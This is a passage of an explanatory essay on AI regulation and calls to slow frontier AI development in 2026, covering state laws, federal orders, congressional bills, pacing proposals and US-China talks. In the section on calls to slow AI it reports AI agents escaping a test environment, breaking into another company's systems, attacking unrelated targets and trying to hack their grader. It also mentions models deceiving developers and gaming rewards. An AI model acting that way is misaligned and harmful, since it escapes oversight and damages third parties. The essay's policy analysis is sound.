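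The duty to report incidents also leaves out some of the most useful warnings. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer can count without an injury, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The escapes that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 apparently injured nobody, so the companies might not have had to report them under any of the three laws.

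The revenue threshold also lets a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing spend billions of dollars on a dangerous model without having to publish a framework or summarise its internal risks, unless it belongs to a larger company. SB 1047 would have covered such a laboratory, because that bill's threshold was based on training costs instead of sales.

The laws mainly inform other people of an existential danger. That can be enough when a company would fix a problem once it knew about it, or when employees and customers can put pressure on it, but not when a company knows the risk and continues because it fears losing a race. California's legislators acknowledged this in SB 53, which says that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

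### Federal orders and the voluntary review

A president can issue an executive order without a vote in Congress, and the next president can revoke it just as easily. In October 2023, Joe Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and share safety test results. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

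Trump's administration moved back towards testing after Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown security flaws in April 2026. An early draft of a new executive order would have made government vetting mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A later draft asked for access 90 days before release. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Trump delayed that draft because of concerns about regulation. On 2 June he signed a version that asks for access at most 30 days before release.

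The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs the National Security Agency to use a classified test to decide which models have dangerous hacking abilities. Developers may then let the government examine those models before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order says it does not authorise mandatory licences.

Officials had 60 days to design the review and announced that they had finished it on 3 August, two days late. They did not disclose the document, the tests or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The document was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Secrecy about the hacking tests is reasonable, since developers could otherwise train models to pass them, but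 the secrecy also prevents outsiders from knowing what happens when a model fails.

The Commerce Department already had a testing centre, which by May 2026 had voluntary agreements with five leading companies and had completed more than 40 assessments. The centre had no permanent basis in law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, so a future administration could close it. Kornbluh (2026) points out in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that the centre's budget is about $10 million a year, while the Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion on overseeing drugs. NASA's search for asteroids gets four times the centre's budget.

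### Nineteen days of export controls

The federal government showed in June 2026 that it could act much faster. Ten days after Trump signed the order on voluntary testing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models, even a foreign employee in the United States. Officials worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

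The department relied on a 2018 export control law, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The department let selected partners use Mythos again on 26 June, and Anthropic restored access to both models by 1 July, nineteen days after the first letter. As with Britain's lockdown, officials could act within days because legislators had given them the power years earlier.

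Export controls are a poor substitute for a law on dangerous AI. The letter restricted who could use two models but did not stop Anthropic's American staff from training new ones. The department never explained its decision, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026), and the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over military uses of AI. Outsiders therefore could not judge whether the danger justified the order. A dedicated law could require officials to give reasons and let a court review them quickly.

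### Attempts to override state laws

Federal law can override (preempt) state law. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI rules for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI rules, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, however, and Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act shortly afterwards.

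The law firm Pillsbury reports that the Justice Department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. In June 2026, members of both parties drafted a bill that would temporarily override some state laws. Companies fairly complain that fifty different sets of rules would be expensive to follow, but the three frontier laws are similar enough that a company can reuse most of its paperwork.

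Whether a federal override of state AI laws makes people safer depends on what replaces them. Illinois legislators tried to prepare for this by letting companies follow federal rules instead of the state's only if the federal rules also require independent audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. Congress could still override that condition.

### Bills before Congress

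By late 2026 members of Congress had proposed measures ranging from incident reports to a ban on superintelligence. Kornbluh, who favours strict regulation, describes the members' proposals below. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) describes Anthropic's draft bill, which the company circulated privately in Congress before Politico published it in October.

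| Proposal | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| Casar and Sanders | Ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI |
| Lieu and Moran | Make the largest developers keep a working off switch for their most powerful models |
| Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Make developers report safety incidents |
| Beyer and Jacobs | Have government-assigned testers check models before release or wide internal use; make developers liable for foreseeable injuries; let states go further |
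| Kelly | Give agencies six months to define levels of hazard and the safeguards each level needs |
| Anthropic's draft | Require no licence for evaluators; let the government block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court; override some state laws |

Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic called the draft's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The standard of proof may matter more than that wording, because a judge might not call a 10% chance of catastrophe imminent, even though nobody would board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing. The bill from Beyer and Jacobs would have models tested first, so the government would not have to prove the danger in court before anyone had examined the model.

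### Why Congress is slow

AI affects national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection, so several congressional committees share responsibility for it. These committees rarely act together, according to the Straits Times article *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Senators have discussed creating a single AI committee but have not agreed to do so.

A bill must then pass both chambers. In the Senate, opponents can filibuster it unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. If the president vetoes it, an override takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If a bill had a 70% chance of getting through each of four stages (committee, the House, the Senate and the president), its overall chance would be 0.7^4, or 24%. In the three states with frontier laws, Democrats held the governorship and both chambers, and a simple majority could pass a bill. New York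 and Illinois also saved time by copying California's text.

Elections shorten the legislative year. When Congress returned on 14 September 2026, the House had four legislative days left before members went home to campaign, and none of its AI bills was close to passing.

Companies lobby hardest against the rules that would cost them most. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but supported the Illinois law, which mostly requires what leading developers already do voluntarily.

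Many members of Congress also fear losing to China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that an emergency session to regulate AI would make the United States lose the race and threaten every American. In the two-country game described earlier, a country that acts alone loses. That is a serious argument against a long unilateral American pause, but a much weaker one against requiring incident reports or a working off switch, which would hardly slow a company down.

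### The case for slowness

The procedures that delay good laws also prevent bad ones. Legislators who hurry may lock in the wrong rule, as the EU partly did with its compute threshold. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the bill's threshold starting in 2027. The enacted state laws instead keep the threshold at 10^26 operations until legislators amend them, so it will become outdated like the EU's.

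Hasty rules can also protect large companies from competition. A $5 million audit costs a company with $500 million in sales 1% of its revenue, but a company with $50 billion in sales only 0.01%. The state laws avoid most of this problem by exempting smaller companies from audits and frameworks, but this also exempts a well-funded laboratory with no sales.

Newsom's veto is a useful test of whether waiting helps. After it, California got a law that companies accepted and other states copied. But in 2026, more than two years after the veto, an expert report that Newsom had commissioned included a stronger version of a duty he had rejected. It proposed making laboratories prove that their shutdown mechanisms work, and letting the state order a dangerous model shut down. By then, AI could do programming tasks many times as long as those it could do at the time of the veto.

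The case for legislating slowly is strongest for detailed technical standards, which may soon be out of date, and for rules that are hard to repeal. It is weaker for a reporting duty or a reserve power with an expiry date, because legislators can let either lapse if it proves useless. If they wait to create a power, they may not have it when they need it.

### The 2026 midterms and the next Congress

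Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on 3 November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), doubts that AI decided many races but thinks strong legislation has become much more likely. Congress can hold hearings without the president's consent, and these could bring out information that the state laws leave confidential.

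Passing a law is harder because Trump has resisted rules that could slow the industry, and Democrats disagree among themselves about whether to ban superintelligence or start with testing and reports. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants audits for all frontier developers, sees "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress, according to an Associated Press report published by WPXI. In the same report, Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggests that Democrats build on the White House's own legislative framework from March 2026. That framework covers children's safety, electricity costs and copyright, so a compromise based on it might pass without doing much about existential risk.

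If Congress took as long as California did over SB 53, almost nine months from introduction to signature, a bill introduced in January 2027 would become law in late September. If agencies then had six months to write standards, as in Kelly's proposal, the rules would be ready around March 2028. *AI 2027* forecasts AI that can replace human researchers before then. Congress could make an off-switch requirement or a power to halt training binding on the day the president signed the bill.

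## Calls to slow AI development in 2026

Between June and December 2026, executives and employees of the leading AI companies called for slower development, and many of them asked governments for help. When chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, by contrast, an executive at the largest CFC producer called their theory speculative. By early December 2026 none of the AI proposals had become law, although some companies had adopted limits voluntarily.

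### From the June essay to the September call

In June 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that if recent trends lasted another year or two, AI would probably amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", while Congress can take several years to act. He explained that Anthropic had not asked for strict rules sooner because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws such as California's SB 53. Amodei now wanted a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block or reverse the release of a model that failed safety tests. He feared that governments' first steps were at least a year behind the technology.

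In July OpenAI's models left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" evaluating them. Nobody was harmed and the financial damage was minimal. According to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), by early August OpenAI had detailed how the agents coordinated, and more hacks by AI agents had become public.

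On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta soon signed its request for Washington's help with a plan to slow AI (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). One signer, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration in AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Another, Alex Zhao, warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

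In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Shortly afterwards, Jacob Coxon, a scientist at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control" (Sharma, 2026, *From AI race to AI brakes*). Jon Benton, who had recently left Anthropic, said that AI companies were spending too little on safety.

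On 12 September Amodei called for a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up its own development, as METR later found at Anthropic, and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what badly aligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He had opposed a pause in 2023 because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He thought an extra year or two of safety research on the 2026 models could greatly reduce the risk.

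### How companies and governments replied

Leaders of rival companies agreed with Amodei within days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to admit outside evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. OpenAI had already paused training of its newest model for just over two weeks. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind linked the essay to his July proposal for an industry body to test frontier models before release. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent auditors, but warned against letting a handful of organisations control the technology.

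Political leaders were less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed an emergency session for much the same reason. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

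On 29 September, 17 days after the essay, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia committed themselves to four layers of oversight:

- internal controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended
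- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the auditors' reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The one-page accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's Nadella attended but did not sign. The text leaves open the possibility of later laws, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. The accord met the call for outside checks but not for a slower pace, because none of the four layers limits how capable a model may become or how quickly a company may build the next one.

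### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's plan had three steps: put independent evaluators inside each company, coordinate among companies in democratic countries, and then seek agreement with China and other authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

Embedded evaluators would have much the same access as employees to offices, internal systems and risk assessments. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, they could publish their findings, subject to limited confidentiality and security restrictions. Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Attending meetings and reading training records would give evaluators a better chance of spotting shortcuts in training, which an auditor cannot detect from the finished model alone.

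According to thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic and OpenAI have since given evaluators some access, but less than employees have, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators also can't stop the work if a company breaks a promise, though they can report it. They are mainly useful for making other agreements possible, since a company is more likely to slow down if it can find out whether its rivals have.

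### A wait before a model helps build the next

On 30 November, Amodei outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies would have to assess risks before training a model, before using it internally and before selling it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block dangerous ones. States could set stricter rules in most areas. The outline was stricter than the draft bill Anthropic had circulated in Congress.

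The most novel part is a "speed limit". After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop its successor. Staff could keep working with older models in the meantime. Suppose the next model would take 180 days to build with the old AI:

| Speed-up from the new model | Time to build the next if used at once | After a 14-day wait | After a 90-day wait |
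|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 90 days | 97 days | 135 days |
| 10 times | 18 days | 31 days | 99 days |

With a tenfold speed-up and a 90-day wait, the company does half the work in the first 90 days at the old speed and the other half in 9 days. A wait of w days delays the next model by w × (1 − 1/s) days, where s is the speed-up, provided the company has not finished that model before the wait ends. The delay is therefore short while AI helps only modestly and much longer once AI does most of the research, which is when people most need time to check the results.

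The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it had used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems. With a twofold speed-up, the 14-day wait delays the next model by a week.

According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the wait does not apply to work on safety and security, and the company itself decides which work counts. Some research, such as a better way to find errors in a model's reasoning, can make a model both safer and more capable. A law would have to distinguish safety and security work from capability work, and define how much stronger a model must be before the wait applies.

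### OpenAI's capability limits

Hours after Amodei's November essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had sufficient safeguards, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. They say the test for passing the first limit should be whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

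Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text. Pachocki reports its logarithm in *Perplexity and Intelligence*:

L = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ.

Here n is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. The perplexity is e^L. If a model gave every correct token a probability of 50%, L would be 0.69 and the perplexity would be 2, as though the model were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. The probabilities below follow from Pachocki's figures if he uses natural logarithms.

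| Model | L | Typical probability given to the correct token | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A 2026 model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Small improvements in prediction brought large and unexpected new abilities. Pachocki argues that a limit on perplexity would also restrain abilities that nobody has yet thought to test for, whether people or AI did the research behind them. He wants companies to stop at an agreed perplexity until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

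Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. After the initial training on text, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. This can greatly improve its abilities without changing its perplexity. Kaplan compared OpenAI's figures with a capability index that Anthropic uses, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*:

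| Model | L | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Kaplan added that companies could manipulate the measure, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to earn rewards in unintended ways. Each company also measures perplexity on its own data and in its own units, so outsiders cannot compare the levels directly, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

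Pachocki had conceded several of these weaknesses, including the effect of reasoning and the difficulty of comparing companies. He also acknowledged that nobody knows the lowest achievable value. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error if that value is 0.60, but less than a quarter if it is 0.40.

Kaplan prefers a combination of capability scores after full training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, embedded auditors and a waiting period. This combination is harder to evade but also harder to write into a short agreement. He also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. They would fall below the threshold in the California, New York and Illinois laws, even though some are among the world's most capable models.

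OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that crossed it, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

### A ban on superintelligence

Some campaigners and members of Congress want to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, rather than control its pace. Under one proposal, countries would sign a treaty not to develop it until they knew how to do so safely. Governments would have to limit large training runs, track advanced chips and inspect data centres.

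Supporters accept that a ban would be costly for industry and financial markets, but consider a race more dangerous. A ban would reduce disputes over whether a company's safeguards are good enough. But governments would still have to define a prohibited system before anyone had built one, and violations would become harder to find as AI methods needed less computing power. Countries would also give up more of the benefits of AI than under a 90-day wait, so they would have more reason to refuse or cheat.

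### Rivalry and antitrust law

Executives who wanted to slow AI development could have started with their own companies. In June Anthropic rejected stopping alone because that would change which company led the field without producing wider deliberation. It wanted several leading companies in different countries to stop under the same conditions and verify one another's compliance (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI's leaders said their September pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, and that they did not know whether rivals followed comparable standards.

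The two-country game described earlier, applied to two companies, shows how often evaluators would have to catch cheating to deter it. If both companies hold back, each gains 2. A company that secretly continues gains 4 if it is not caught and 0 if it is, because the agreement collapses. Cheating is worth 4 × (1 − q) on average, where q is the probability of detection, so evaluators deter it if they catch more than half of all cheats. If a company thinks winning the race is worth 40 rather than 4, evaluators must catch more than 95%. Trump said at the signing of the accord that there would probably be no second place. Leaders who believe that will demand very strict inspections before they trust any agreement.

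Antitrust law is another obstacle because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei asked the government for a limited exemption for safety talks, while Altman thought companies could start without one. On 18 September, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Even if the suit fails, it could discourage executives from discussing a pause.

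A law that made every company wait 60 days would largely avoid the problem, since companies could obey it without agreeing with each other on anything. It would also reassure a cautious company that its American rivals had to wait too, but it would not bind companies in China.

### What the United States and China put in writing

After a state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the channel in his November essay. The channel could help either government avoid mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it does not restrict what either country may build.

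Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that, according to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included this promise.

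Amodei wants to negotiate with China while denying it advanced chips and protecting American models from theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. These goals are in tension. A larger American lead would make a slowdown safer for the United States, but Chinese leaders may then see the slowdown as a way to make that lead permanent.

American and Soviet negotiators failed to resolve a similar dispute in 1946. That June, Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for an international authority that would control dangerous atomic activities, from uranium mining onwards, and inspect every country. No member of the Security Council would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs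 first, and refused to give up its veto. The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan in December by 10 votes to 0, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet support the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

The American and Soviet governments both knew in 1946 that atomic weapons were dangerous, but they disagreed about who should give up an advantage first and whether to trust the inspectors. AI negotiators face the same questions, and some AI rules would be harder to check than a ban on bombs. Inspectors can find a uranium plant or a very large data centre, but a waiting period governs how a company uses software on computers it already has. Without people inside the company, a foreign government could hardly tell whether the company was complying.

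### Objections to the warnings and the remedies

Critics suspected the companies' motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that when Amodei proposed a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The sale in November raised $81.3 billion. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control.

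The charge fits some of the proposals better than others. Expensive audits and standards written by the leading companies could keep smaller competitors out. A waiting period only for frontier models would mostly slow the leaders and let others catch up. Commercial motives are a good reason not to let companies write the rules, which is Karpf's main point, but they do not show that the danger is invented. Coxon resigned from the company instead of profiting from its success.

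The blog Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't verify Anthropic's six-week delay because they never saw the original schedule. Anthropic also released three new models between Amodei's first and second essays: Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Tech Trenches does believe that Anthropic postponed something, since the company had mentioned a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

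The same author complains of hearing such alarms since 2019. That year OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later without serious consequences. In 2023 Musk and many others asked for a six-month pause, companies did not pause, and no catastrophe followed. This record is a reason to doubt confident predictions of disaster, but it is not strong evidence about models that can now hack other companies without instructions. Amodei's warning about a swarm is unusually easy to check because he gave it a timeframe of 6 to 12 months. If AI is still far from that ability in September 2027, governments should give his next forecast less weight.

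Others think pacing is much too weak. The blogger thezvi supports most of Amodei's principles but doubts that risk reports and audits will have any effect, since companies can comply with only the letter of a reporting law. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. As thezvi notes, that is an objection to pausing alone, and Amodei has not said whether he would want a pause that everyone joined. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would find that out.

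### Binding and voluntary measures

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies | Voluntary at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Controls and audits under the White House accord | Voluntary for the six signatories |
| 14-day wait and delayed training run | Voluntary at Anthropic, which decides when to end them |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Proposed for a federal law |
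| Limits based on perplexity | Proposed; OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures |
| US–China incident channel | Announced; sets no limit on development |
| Ban on superintelligence | Proposed |

The binding rules in force, such as California's reporting duties and the EU's requirements for the most capable models, came from laws passed before June. The EU gained its enforcement powers in August under a 2024 timetable, and was using them to question OpenAI and Anthropic about the July incidents.

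Voluntary measures came much faster. OpenAI stopped training its newest model without waiting for a law, and the accord took less than three weeks. But companies can abandon these measures just as quickly, and they are most likely to do so when a competitor is about to overtake them. Amodei himself wrote that nobody should trust large technology companies' self-regulation as a complete solution. He thought a dangerous swarm might become possible as early as March 2027, two months after the new Congress meets.
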